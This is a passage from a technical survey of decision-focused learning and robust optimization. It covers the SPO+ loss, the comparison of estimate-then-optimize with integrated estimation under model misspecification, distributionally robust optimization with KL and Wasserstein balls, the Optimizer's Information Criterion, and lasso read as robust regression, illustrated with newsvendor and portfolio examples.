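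The SPO loss is hard to minimize directly. A small change in the prediction usually leaves the route unchanged, and occasionally switches it all at once. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient-based training has nothing to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived a convex substitute, SPO+, which compares decisions under the artificial costs $2\hat c - c$:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = (2\hat c - c)^\top w^*(c) - \min_{w\in S}\,(2\hat c - c)^\top w,$$

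where $S$ is the set of feasible decisions. The loss is the amount by which the truly best decision falls short of the optimum under these costs. When the prediction is exact, $2\hat c - c$ equals $c$ and the loss is zero.

SPO+ is never smaller than the regret. To see this, replace the minimum by the value at one particular decision, $w^*(\hat c)$. This can only lower the loss, and the result rearranges to

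$$2\big[\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)\big] + \big[c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)\big].$$

The first bracket is at least zero because $w^*(\hat c)$ is optimal under $\hat c$, and the second is the regret. With two routes, if the better one is faster by $g$ minutes and the model predicts a gap of $\hat g$, SPO+ equals $\max(0,\, g - 2\hat g)$. The close forecast above has $g = 5$ and $\hat g = -1$, so its SPO+ loss is 7. The loss falls steadily as the prediction improves and reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true gap. The decision-focused line meets that condition on every row. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that in a simple special case SPO+ equals the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers.

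They also proved that minimizing SPO+ is equivalent to minimizing the SPO loss when the full distribution of costs is known, continuous, and symmetric about its mean. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, extended this to predictors that nearly minimize SPO+, proving bounds under which a small excess in SPO+ implies a small excess in regret.

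In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments on shortest paths and portfolios, the advantage of SPO+ over ordinary regression generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees.

Low regret doesn't make the forecast trustworthy, however. A model that predicts 2 minutes for route A and 10 for route B also has an SPO+ loss of zero, yet the trip takes 18 minutes longer than forecast. Correcting such forecasts before using them can undo the training. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), a study of batteries that trade electricity, finds that SPO+ bounds regret only if the optimizer uses the same forecast that entered the loss. Clipping the forecast to a permitted range before optimizing can cause positive regret even when the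 SPO+ loss is zero. In the route example, a floor of 15 minutes would turn the predictions of 2 and 10 into a tie. A cautious adjustment therefore has to be included in training for the predictor to account for it.

Elmachtoub and Grigas's version of decision-focused learning also needs the whole cost vector for each past case, including the times on roads the driver didn't take. The refugee agency's records contain only each person's outcome in the city where they were placed. To compute the regret of sending them elsewhere, the agency would first have to estimate the missing outcomes, which brings back the problem of poor coverage.

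### Separate or integrated estimation

If decision-focused training helps when the model is wrong, it might seem a safe default when the model is right. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, showed that with enough data it is then worse than ordinary estimation. They considered costs that are nonlinear in an uncertain quantity such as demand. The analyst has $n$ independent observations and a family of probability distributions with parameter $\theta$. Let $w_\theta$ be the best decision if $\theta$ is correct. They compared three methods:

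- Estimate-then-optimize fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, and then takes the decision $w_\theta$.
- Integrated estimation and optimization picks the $\theta$ whose decision $w_\theta$ would have cost least on average in the data. This is decision-focused learning.
- Sample average approximation uses no model and picks whichever decision would have cost least on average in the data.

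If the model family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. To compare them, Elmachtoub and colleagues multiplied the regret by $n$ and derived its limiting distribution. In the limit, estimate-then-optimize has the stochastically smallest regret, meaning that its regret is no more likely than that of the other methods to exceed any given threshold. Integrated estimation comes second and sample averaging third. The ordering therefore applies to bad outcomes as well as the average, and it also holds when the decision must satisfy constraints.

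The proof relies on the shape of the cost near the optimum. The true cost is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the parameter causes a regret that is roughly quadratic in that error:

$$R(w_{\hat\theta}) \approx \tfrac12 (\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the true cost. The formula is the same for separate and integrated estimation, so only the spread of $\hat\theta$ matters. By the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible spread in large samples. Integrated estimation in turn beats sample averaging because the model rules out some wrong decisions. If every small change in the decision corresponds to a change in the parameter, the model rules out nothing nearby and the two perform equally.

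The newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand, is an example. In the paper's experiments, each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 5, so the best order is the level that demand stays below five times out of six. If demand is normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation known to be 1, this level is the mean plus 0.97. Estimate-then-optimize adds 0.97 to the sample mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. With a single product, integrated estimation and sample averaging both order the level that five sixths of the observed demands stayed below. In large samples the variance of that level is about 2.2 times that of the sample mean, so the average regret is 2.2 times as large, about $1.67/n$ against $0.75/n$. The regret is larger because integrated estimation uses only how many observations fall above or below the order, while maximum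 likelihood also uses their exact values.

Suppose the analyst wrongly sets the standard deviation to 2. With estimate-then-optimize, the shop still estimates the mean correctly but orders 0.97 too much. As it collects more data, its regret approaches about 0.50, a third of the lowest achievable cost. With integrated estimation, the shop's estimate of the mean ends up 0.97 too low, which exactly offsets the excess caused by the wrong standard deviation, and its regret approaches zero.

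Such a perfect offset is not always possible. When several products share one parameter, the best value for one may be wrong for another. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that under misspecification the large-sample regret of estimate-then-optimize is at least that of integrated estimation, and that the regret of sample averaging goes to zero. This reverses the ranking for a correct model. The dose example is an extreme case because no line through the origin leads to a good dose, so integrated estimation cannot find a better line.

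In their main newsvendor simulations, Elmachtoub and colleagues gave five products normal demand with means of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst knew the ratios between the means but not their scale. In the misspecified version, the model used standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Across 50 simulations with samples of 10 to 50 observations, estimate-then-optimize did best and sample averaging worst under the correct model. The order reversed under the wrong model, even at these small sample sizes. The result was similar when they capped total orders at 40.

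They then moved the assumed standard deviations step by step from the correct values to the wrong ones. As the model got worse, the ranking gradually reversed, and the regret of both model-based methods stopped falling with more data.

The portfolio problem was to trade off an investment's average return against its variance. The correct model used the true standard deviation of each of the two assets, and the wrong model swapped them. Over 100 simulations, again with 10 to 50 observations, the three methods ranked in the same order as in the newsvendor problem.

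Sample averaging does best under misspecification because it uses no model. But if the decision depends on features, such as the day's weather, and no two days are alike, it can find the perfect order for each past day without helping to choose the next day's order. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore compared only the two model-based methods in such problems. When demand depended on two features, estimate-then-optimize again did better if the model was correct, and integrated estimation did better if it was wrong.

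*Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) cites a similar result for linear costs by Hu, Kallus and Mao, who found that when the model is correct, the regret of ordinary least squares goes to zero faster than that of direct regret minimization.

Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a model rich enough to contain the truth may need so many parameters that a smaller, wrong model does better on limited data. The results above therefore do not mean that an analyst should always use the richer model.

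### The size and direction of misspecification

Real models are almost always somewhat wrong, so a theory that only separates right models from wrong ones gives little guidance. Even a tiny misspecification makes integrated estimation the better choice once there is enough data, but when data is limited, the error may matter less than the extra noise that integrated estimation adds.

In the one-product newsvendor, suppose the true standard deviation is $1+\delta$ but the analyst assumes 1. Estimate-then-optimize then orders about $0.97\delta$ too little, which adds roughly $0.70\delta^2$ to its regret, while its lower noise reduces regret by about $0.92/n$. The two effects cancel when $\delta$ is about $1.14/\sqrt n$. With 100 observations, estimate-then-optimize is better as long as the assumed standard deviation is within about 11% of the true value. With 10,000 observations, it must be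 within about 1%.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of this trade-off. It lets the distance between the truth and the model shrink like $n^{-\alpha}$, a mathematical device for keeping misspecification comparable to sampling noise, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret when misspecification is much smaller than the noise ($\alpha > 1/2$), and sample averaging does when it is much larger ($\alpha < 1/2$). At $\alpha = 1/2$, the average regret is the sum of a variance term and a bias term. Estimate-then-optimize has the lowest variance and the highest bias, sample averaging has the highest variance and no bias, and integrated estimation is in between on both. Which method has the lowest regret then depends on the problem; in the paper's newsvendor simulations of this case,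 it was integrated estimation.

The direction of the misspecification also matters. Lan and colleagues show that even estimate-then-optimize has no bias to first order when the truth departs from the model in a direction the model can move by changing its parameters. For example, a normal model may have a known standard deviation and an unknown mean, while the true distribution gives slightly more weight to high values. The true distribution is no longer normal, but a small tilt of this kind is nearly the same as a shift in the mean, so the fitted mean absorbs it. The model cannot absorb a change in spread because its standard deviation is fixed, which is why such a change caused bias in the newsvendor example. This condition depends only on the model and the data, so an analyst can apply it without knowing the decision.

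*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares separate and integrated estimation at finite sample sizes. It splits the regret into three parts: a constant that remains even with unlimited data, a part of order $1/\sqrt n$, and a part of order $1/n$. The constant is never larger under integrated estimation than under separate estimation, and the $1/\sqrt n$ part is zero under integrated estimation.

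The second benefit comes from the parameter each method approaches. Integrated estimation approaches the one with the lowest true cost, where the cost is flat and small errors hardly matter. Maximum likelihood approaches the one that fits the data best, where the cost may slope, so each error in the parameter changes the regret in proportion. In the newsvendor example with the doubled standard deviation, the slope is about 0.84 per unit of stock, and with 100 observations the regret of estimate-then-optimize varies by about 0.08 around its limit of 0.50. This variation averages to zero, so it makes the regret less predictable without raising its mean.

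Estimate-then-optimize can still have an advantage in the $1/n$ part. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that when the model is nearly right, estimate-then-optimize makes extremely large regrets less likely, up to a statistical error that vanishes as the data grow. They found no general ordering for moderate regrets.

### When a decision-focused loss overfits

Integrated estimation is noisier because it learns from decisions that look best in the data. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) examines this problem for linear costs. The usual training loss is empirical regret, which compares the model's decision on each past case with the decision that turned out best in that case. A decision can turn out best through luck, so the comparison brings the optimizer's curse into the training data.

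Suppose five options all cost zero on average. One always costs zero, and the other four vary independently and symmetrically around zero. The steady option is cheapest only when the other four all cost more than zero, which happens one time in 16. Training therefore concentrates on predicting the costs of the variable options and may neglect the steady one, although it is just as good on average. More data don't change how often each option is cheapest, so this bias can persist even with a large dataset.

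A small dataset causes a different problem. Schutte and colleagues describe a stand owner who turns each day's chocolate into hot chocolate, cookies or ice cream, depending on the temperature. In the data, hot chocolate earned the most on cold days and ice cream on hot ones. Cookies were never the best choice on a recorded day, though they probably would be in mild weather. A model has zero empirical regret if it picks the best product on every recorded day, even if it predicts absurdly low profits for cookies at every temperature. Training on squared error would at least have made the model learn from the recorded cookie profits.

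In principle, empirical regret is a sound target, because averaged over the true distribution it has the same minimizers as the regret the analyst cares about. But the data are finite, and practical methods do not follow its exact gradient. SPO+, for instance, lowers the predicted costs of the decision that turned out best and raises those of the decision that looks best under the artificial costs $2\hat c - c$. The update pushes the model towards the first decision even if it turned out best by luck.

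Schutte and colleagues propose three losses with steadier targets:

- The robust optimization loss replaces the decision that turned out best with the one that has the lowest worst-case cost when the observed costs may be off by a limited percentage, both individually and in total.
- The top-$k$ loss compares the model's decision with the $k$ best decisions for the observed costs, so that a close second also counts.
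- The nearest-neighbor loss averages the regret over the $k$ past cases with the most similar features, after blending each neighbor's costs with those of the case itself.

The nearest-neighbor loss is a form of shrinkage. If $\bar c$ is the average cost vector of the neighbors and $\lambda$ the blending weight, the part of the loss that depends on the model is the cost of its decision under

$$\lambda \bar c + (1-\lambda)c.$$

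Each noisy observation moves towards a local average before the model learns from it. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss is ordinary empirical regret. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the noise but can blur real differences between cases, especially when data are scarce. Unlike Bayesian shrinkage, the loss uses the same weight however noisy each cost is.

The robust optimization loss uses a worst-case calculation only during training. The trained predictor still gives a single forecast, which an ordinary solver optimizes.

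Schutte and colleagues tested the losses on three problems with two training methods, SPO+ and one that smooths the choice of decision by adding random noise to the predicted costs. Training with the robust losses generally gave lower average regret on test data than training with empirical regret, and took about as long for the same number of passes over the data. The decision stage was the same throughout, so the gain came entirely from how the predictor was trained.

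Regularization can help for the same reason. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) compares a decision-focused method with and without a regularizer on the predicted costs. The regularized version had lower regret in both types of problem tested. In a toy problem, the unregularized model learned to avoid a particular decision on the training cases where it was the wrong one, but still made it on some validation cases.

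All these methods still aim for low average regret, but *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains the predictor to minimize average regret over the worst fraction of cases (conditional value at risk). This does put caution into the estimate, since training may raise overall average regret to avoid very bad decisions. The optimizer again receives a single forecast, whereas *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) combines the SPO approach with a robust decision stage.

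## Robust decisions: worst cases, penalties and what they cost

A robust decision stage works from a set of possibilities instead of a single forecast. It finds the worst case in the set for each decision and picks the decision whose worst case is least bad. The estimate at the center of the set can be unadjusted, because the caution comes from the size and shape of the set.

The older version is robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973. If decision $x$ costs $h(x,\xi)$ and the uncertain quantity $\xi$ can lie anywhere in a set $\Xi$, the analyst solves

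$$\min_x \max_{\xi\in\Xi} h(x,\xi).$$

This requires no probabilities, so a remote extreme counts as much as an everyday value. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that the resulting decisions can be too conservative for practical use, which led researchers to distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In DRO the uncertain object is the probability distribution itself:

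$$\min_x \max_{Q\in\mathcal U} \mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)].$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution that the analyst treats as possible.

Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to a 1958 study by Scarf, who solved the newsvendor problem for a shop that knows only the mean and variance of demand. The table uses the costs from the earlier newsvendor example, 1 for each unsold unit and 5 for each unit of unmet demand, and assumes demand has a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the true expected cost if demand is normal.

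| What the shop assumes | Order above mean demand | Forecast cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is normal | 0.97 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Any distribution with this mean and standard deviation (DRO) | 0.89 | 2.24 | 1.50 |
| Any demand within 3 of the mean (robust optimization) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.05 |

Robust optimization costs the shop a third more than necessary. DRO adds almost nothing to the shop's costs because the order barely changes, but its forecast is about 50% too high. That forecast is based on an odd worst-case distribution, in which demand is 2.24 above the mean one time in six and 0.45 below it otherwise. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so an ambiguity set defined by those two values always includes some distributions that a shop with good records could rule out.

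### The dual-norm penalty

In many problems the worst case reduces to a simple penalty. Let $r$ be the vector of true values of the options, $\hat r$ its estimate, and $w$ a vector of weights on the options, so that a decision is worth $r^\top w$. Suppose the estimate may be off by any vector $e$ whose $p$-norm, $\|e\|_p = (\sum_i |e_i|^p)^{1/p}$, is at most $\delta$. The worst-case value of $w$ is then

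$$\min_{\|e\|_p\le\delta} (\hat r+e)^\top w = \hat r^\top w - \delta\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

By Hölder's inequality, $e^\top w$ is never below $-\|e\|_p\|w\|_q$, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. For every $w$, some error vector of the allowed size reaches this limit. The analyst can therefore solve the ordinary problem with a penalty on the size of $w$, and the shape of the error set determines which norm measures that size.

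Now let $w$ be a probability distribution over the options, such as a policy. Its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the choice of norm matters a great deal.

With the max-norm ($p=\infty$), each option's value may be off by up to $\delta$, whatever the errors in the others. The dual norm of a distribution over options is the sum of its weights, which is always 1, so the worst case lowers every distribution's estimated value by exactly $\delta$. This lowers the forecast but leaves the best decision the same as the plug-in decision. The margin would have to differ between options to affect the decision, as it does in a lower confidence bound.

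With the $\ell_1$ norm ($p=1$), the errors in all the options may add up to at most $\delta$. The dual norm is the largest single weight, because the worst case puts the whole error on the option that the decision relies on most. Suppose three options have estimated values of 10, 9 and 5. Their worst-case values are:

| Total error allowed | All weight on the first | Half on each of the best two | A third on each |
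|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.25 | 7.83 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 | −2 | 3.5 | 4 |

The best decision splits the weight between two options once $\delta$ exceeds 1 and among all three once it exceeds 9. Splitting protects against a large error in one estimate when we don't know which one is wrong. It does not favor well-tested options, since the penalty on an option's weight is the same whether its estimate comes from ten thousand trials or one. If the estimates are accurate, splitting the weight between the best two options gives up 0.5 on average.

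### Ambiguity sets and their radius

When the data are a sample of past outcomes, analysts usually center the ambiguity set on the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which gives each of the $n$ observations probability $1/n$. The set contains all distributions within some radius of $\hat P$. If the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the robust problem turns into the ordinary one.

A KL ball measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a small radius $\rho$, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

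$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h(x,\xi)] + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(h(x,\xi))},$$

so the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the decision's cost. (The KL penalty in RLHF also has a worst-case interpretation, over possible rewards instead of distributions.)

Because KL is not symmetric, the order of its arguments determines whether the worst case can include outcomes that never occurred in the data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that the more common version of the ball excludes any distribution that gives such an outcome a positive probability. A shop with no floods in its records would therefore ignore floods in its worst case. If the ball instead contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le\rho$, an unseen outcome can have a probability of up to $1-e^{-\rho}$, which is 4.9% for $\rho = 0.05$.

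A Wasserstein ball limits how much probability can be moved, and how far, to turn the observed distribution into another, so it includes distributions whose outcomes are near the observed ones but don't match them. When the cost is convex in an uncertain quantity that can take any real value, the penalty is the radius times the steepest rate at which the cost changes with that quantity. In the newsvendor example this rate is 5 for every order, so the penalty is constant and the robust order equals the ordinary one, as with the max-norm ball. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found the same in their inventory model and concluded that this set may be a poor choice there.

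In other problems, the same kind of ball can change the decision. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) considers a cost $w^\top Q w$, where the weights $w$ are nonnegative and sum to 1 and the matrix $Q$ is uncertain. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\theta$ adds $\theta\|w\|_2^2$ to the average cost, which penalizes concentrated weights.

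The choice of set can determine whether caution raises or lowers an order. Gotoh and colleagues simulated 100 days of demand, mostly low with occasional large spikes, for an item that costs 2 and sells for 10, with an additional loss of 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Plain optimization gave an order of 24 units. A ball based on the chi-squared divergence, whose penalty is again the standard deviation of the cost, raised the order to 44 to reduce the large losses when demand spiked. Another set, which limits how much the probability of each observation can rise, penalizes the gap between the average cost and the lowest cost, and it lowered the order to 18. The cost had a higher standard deviation with that order than with the plain one, so it was less robust by that measure.

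The order of 44 also reduced expected profit on the sample, from 13.2 for the plain order to 3.3. A much smaller chi-squared ball still gave an expected profit of 10.3, 22% below the plain order's, for a modest reduction in the spread.

One way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that a KL ball around the empirical distribution cannot do this if the true distribution is continuous. A Wasserstein ball can, but in $m$ dimensions, for $m$ above 2, its standard radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/m}$. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

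A less demanding aim is for the worst-case cost to exceed the true cost with high probability. A KL ball can achieve this without containing the true distribution. Setting $\rho = z^2/(2n)$ makes the penalty equal to $z$ standard errors of the average cost, so in large samples $z = 1.645$ gives a 95% upper bound on the true cost of a given decision. Analysts can also use cross-validation to find the radius whose decisions perform best on held-out data. Gotoh and colleagues argue that a conventional confidence level may have nothing to do with good decisions. They recommend plotting expected cost against sensitivity for a range of radii, so that the decision-maker can see how much expected cost rises with each reduction in sensitivity.

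### The case for DRO

One argument for DRO is that people are averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, and Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence of similar behavior in insurance, finance and other fields. Ambiguity aversion may explain why people want worst-case decisions, but it does not show that such decisions turn out better.

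*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2021) considers an uncertain quantity with $d$ possible values and $T$ independent observations of it. A rule uses the observed frequencies to forecast the cost of each decision, then picks the decision with the lowest forecast. The probability of disappointment is the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the forecast. With plug-in forecasts, which treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, this probability need not vanish as $T$ grows. In the paper's example, where the cost of a fixed decision is the uncertain quantity itself, it approaches one half.

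They therefore require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rT}$, whatever the true distribution, and look for the rule with the lowest forecasts that meets this requirement. DRO over the ball $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le r$ gives the lowest forecast of any such rule on every possible dataset, so there is no trade-off between datasets.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which the probability of observing frequencies close to $\hat P$ is roughly $e^{-T\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|Q)}$ if the true distribution is $Q$. For any $Q$ strictly inside the ball, this probability exceeds the allowed probability of disappointment, so the forecast must be at least as high as the expected cost under $Q$. Distributions outside the ball produce such data so rarely that the forecast need not cover their expected costs. The lowest permissible forecast is therefore the highest expected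 cost within the ball.

The guarantee also has a finite-sample version, in which the probability of disappointment is at most $(T+1)^d e^{-rT}$. The first factor can be large. With five possible values and $r = 0.05$, the exponential alone falls below 5% after 60 observations, but the full bound does so only after about 720.

The optimal form of caution depends on how strong a guarantee the analyst demands. Bennouna and Van Parys (2025), in *Learning and decision-making with data*, found that KL-based DRO is optimal when the probability of disappointment must fall exponentially. Classical robust optimization is optimal if the probability must fall faster, and a variance penalty is optimal if it may fall more slowly.

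These results need no prior, because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. An analyst with reliable prior knowledge could often forecast lower costs. The exponential requirement also keeps the radius at $r$ however much data there is. At $r = 0.05$ the penalty stays near 0.32 standard deviations of the cost, so the robust decision may never converge to the best one.

### The case against DRO

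In *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, Lam (2021) compared formulations by their regret, with empirical optimization (also called sample average approximation) as the baseline. He proved that if the problem is smooth and the sample is large, adding a penalty or a worst case to this baseline cannot, to first order, reduce the regret.

Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the added caution, which shrinks to zero as the data grow. Near the best decision $x^*$, the chosen decision satisfies

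$$\hat x_\lambda - x^* \approx \frac{Y}{\sqrt n} + \lambda K,$$

where $Y$ is normal noise with mean zero and $K$ is the direction in which the caution pushes the decision. The regret is again roughly quadratic in this error. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}Y^\top H Y + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}K^\top H Y + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}K^\top H K.$$

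The first term is the regret of plain empirical optimization. The middle term can be positive or negative, but it averages to zero because the noise is as likely to push the decision toward caution as away from it. The last term is extra regret, which is positive except in degenerate cases.

If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the two extra terms become negligible and caution makes no difference. If it shrinks more slowly, the last term dominates and the regret is of a larger order than the baseline. If it shrinks at exactly the rate $1/\sqrt n$, caution raises the average regret and makes it more variable. Lam expresses the result as second-order stochastic dominance, which means that anyone who prefers lower regret and doesn't prefer more variability should, in the limit, like plain optimization at least as much as the cautious version.

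The theorem covers ridge-type penalties, KL balls and, for convex costs, Wasserstein balls. It is no reason to move the caution to the estimate, either. Lam shows that minimizing expected cost under a Bayesian posterior performs the same in the limit as plugging in a point estimate, because the prior's influence fades.

Lam's result is compatible with the finding of Elmachtoub and colleagues that estimate-then-optimize beats sample averaging when its model is correct. A correct model adds information about the distribution, whereas Lam compares each baseline only with more cautious versions of itself. For parametric models, he also measures regret against the best decision under the member of the fitted family closest to the true distribution, so his theorem guarantees nothing about the true cost if the family is wrong.

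Ridge regression can also lower average error with a suitable penalty, even in large samples. Lam accepts this but calculates that the gain in average regret is of order $1/n^2$, while the regret itself is of order $1/n$. Gotoh and colleagues add that the adjustment that lowers the expected cost is sometimes to optimize for the best distribution in the ball instead of the worst. However, this optimism makes the decision more sensitive to errors in the model.

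### Why both results hold

Van Parys and colleagues ask how low a forecast can be while remaining trustworthy, and Lam asks how good the decision is. A method can do well on the first question and badly on the second, as the newsvendor with normal demand shows. Suppose the shop uses a KL ball whose radius gives a 95% upper bound. The formulas above imply that the shop orders about $1/\sqrt n$ more than it otherwise would, because unmet demand causes the largest losses. Its average regret rises from $1.67/n$ to about $2.41/n$, or by 45%, while the probability that the true cost exceeds the forecast falls from about one half to about 5% in large samples.

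The two quantities also have different scales. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) notes that for linear problems the error in the estimated optimal value is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, while regret is usually second order. A reliable upper bound on the cost therefore needs a margin of order $1/\sqrt n$. In the newsvendor example that margin is about $2.1/\sqrt n$. With 100 observations, the margin is 0.21 and the extra regret is less than 0.01. A shop that must not exceed its budget may accept that regret in exchange for a reliable bound, but it could also keep the plain order and add the margin only to the cost forecast.

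Lam's result holds for smooth problems of fixed dimension with plenty of data, and he lists several cases outside it where caution can improve the decision itself:

- With small samples, some methods for inventory problems beat plain optimization for every possible value of the unknown parameter.
- With many dimensions and only a few that matter, penalties that set most coefficients to zero help considerably.
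- In some problems that are not smooth, the regret of plain optimization falls only like $1/\sqrt n$, and DRO with a chi-squared ball can improve this to $1/n$.
- When an analyst solves many similar problems at once, shrinking their solutions towards a common value helps, as it does for Smith and Winkler's estimates.

The bandit with 20 barely tried arms also lies outside the theorem, since its options are discrete and most have a single observation.

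An experiment on retail orders fits this pattern. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) compares plain optimization with two robust models, averaging over 50 trials at each sample size. With little data, the highest profit came from a robust model that uses only limited information about demand, including its mean absolute deviation. As the data grew, plain optimization and the other robust model, which uses a Wasserstein ball, both overtook it. The Wasserstein model also outperformed plain optimization, which Lam's theorem allows at finite sample sizes.

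### Correcting the forecast without changing the decision

If the decision is already good and only its forecast is too optimistic, the analyst can correct the forecast alone. The Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC) of Iyengar and colleagues does this for a wide class of problems. Suppose the data determine a parameter estimate $\hat\theta$, which in turn determines the decision $x^*(\hat\theta)$. Let $c_i$ be the cost of that decision on observation $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of this cost with respect to the parameter. Let $u_i$ be the value of the influence function for observation $i$, which measures how the parameter estimate would change if that observation had slightly more weight. The corrected estimate of the decision's expected cost is

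$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i g_i^\top u_i.$$

The first term is the average cost in the sample. When an observation shifts the decision in a direction that lowers that observation's own cost, its product in the second sum is negative, which raises the corrected cost.

For plain empirical optimization with a single decision variable, the correction is approximately $V/(nH)$, where $V$ is the variance of the cost's slope across observations and $H$ is the curvature of the expected cost. When the slopes are noisy and the objective is flat, the optimizer can move far to fit noise in the data. In the newsvendor example $V = 5$ and $H = 1.5$, so the correction is about $3.3/n$. The correction is twice the average regret because regret accounts for only half of the disappointment, and the other half comes from the sample's underestimate of the lowest possible cost.

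At 100 observations the correction is 0.033, about a sixth of the margin that the KL ball adds. The OIC makes the forecast right on average, up to an error smaller than $1/n$, but in large samples the true cost still exceeds it about half the time. The Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models, is a special case in which the cost is the negative log-likelihood and the correction is the number of parameters divided by $n$.

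Cross-validation can also correct the forecast. With only a few batches, however, it evaluates decisions made with less data, so its forecast is too pessimistic. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly removes this bias but requires solving the problem $n$ more times. The OIC closely matches that method in large samples and needs only the original solution, but the analyst must be able to compute the gradient and the influence function.

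The criterion can also help choose between decisions. Iyengar and colleagues used 100 observations to estimate the performance of a 40-asset portfolio under DRO with chi-squared balls of different sizes. Judged by the sample average, a radius of zero incorrectly looked best, while the OIC correctly identified the best radius, which was positive. Caution improved the decision here, but setting 40 weights from 100 observations is far from the large-sample setting of Lam's theorem.

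Correcting the forecast is enough when Lam's conditions roughly hold and the decision-maker cares about average cost. Someone who needs a figure that the true cost will rarely exceed must add a wider margin. If the options differ greatly in how much data supports them, the choice itself may be wrong, and correcting the forecast for the chosen option afterward won't change that choice.

Like decision-focused learning, the OIC and the DRO methods built on past outcomes need the loss that every possible decision would have produced on each past occasion. The refugee agency and RLHF developers lack these figures, so a fitted model has to supply them, and neither resampling nor reweighting the data reveals an error the model makes consistently. The analyst can protect against such errors only by including them in the uncertainty set, which requires some idea of how large they are and which options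 they affect.

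## When conservatism in the estimate equals conservatism in the decision

Caution in the estimate and caution in the decision are sometimes the same calculation written in two ways. When they are, the result depends on how much caution people apply and to which options, but not on which stage they assign it to.

### Penalties and perturbed data in regression

Suppose an analyst predicts outcomes from several features with a linear model. Let $A$ be the data matrix, with one row per case and one column per feature, $b$ the vector of outcomes, and $\theta$ the coefficients. Least squares makes the residual vector $b - A\theta$ as short as possible. Lasso, a popular form of regularization, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which shrinks them and sets many of them to exactly zero.

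This looks like caution in the estimate, but Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that it is also a worst-case calculation. Suppose the recorded features contain errors, and the errors in column $i$ form a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $c_i$. Write $\Delta$ for the matrix with columns $\delta_i$. Then

$$\min_\theta \max_{\Delta}\; \|b-(A+\Delta)\theta\|_2 \;=\; \min_\theta\Big\{\|b-A\theta\|_2+\sum_i c_i|\theta_i|\Big\}.$$

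To see why, fix $\theta$. The errors change the residual by $\sum_i\theta_i\delta_i$, a vector of length at most $\sum_i c_i|\theta_i|$, so the right-hand side is an upper bound. The worst errors reach this bound by shifting every column parallel to the residual, in whichever direction lengthens the residual. For example, suppose there is one feature, its coefficient is 2, and the residual is (3, 4), which has length 5. A column error of length 0.5 can stretch the residual to (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6, or $5 + 0.5\times 2$.

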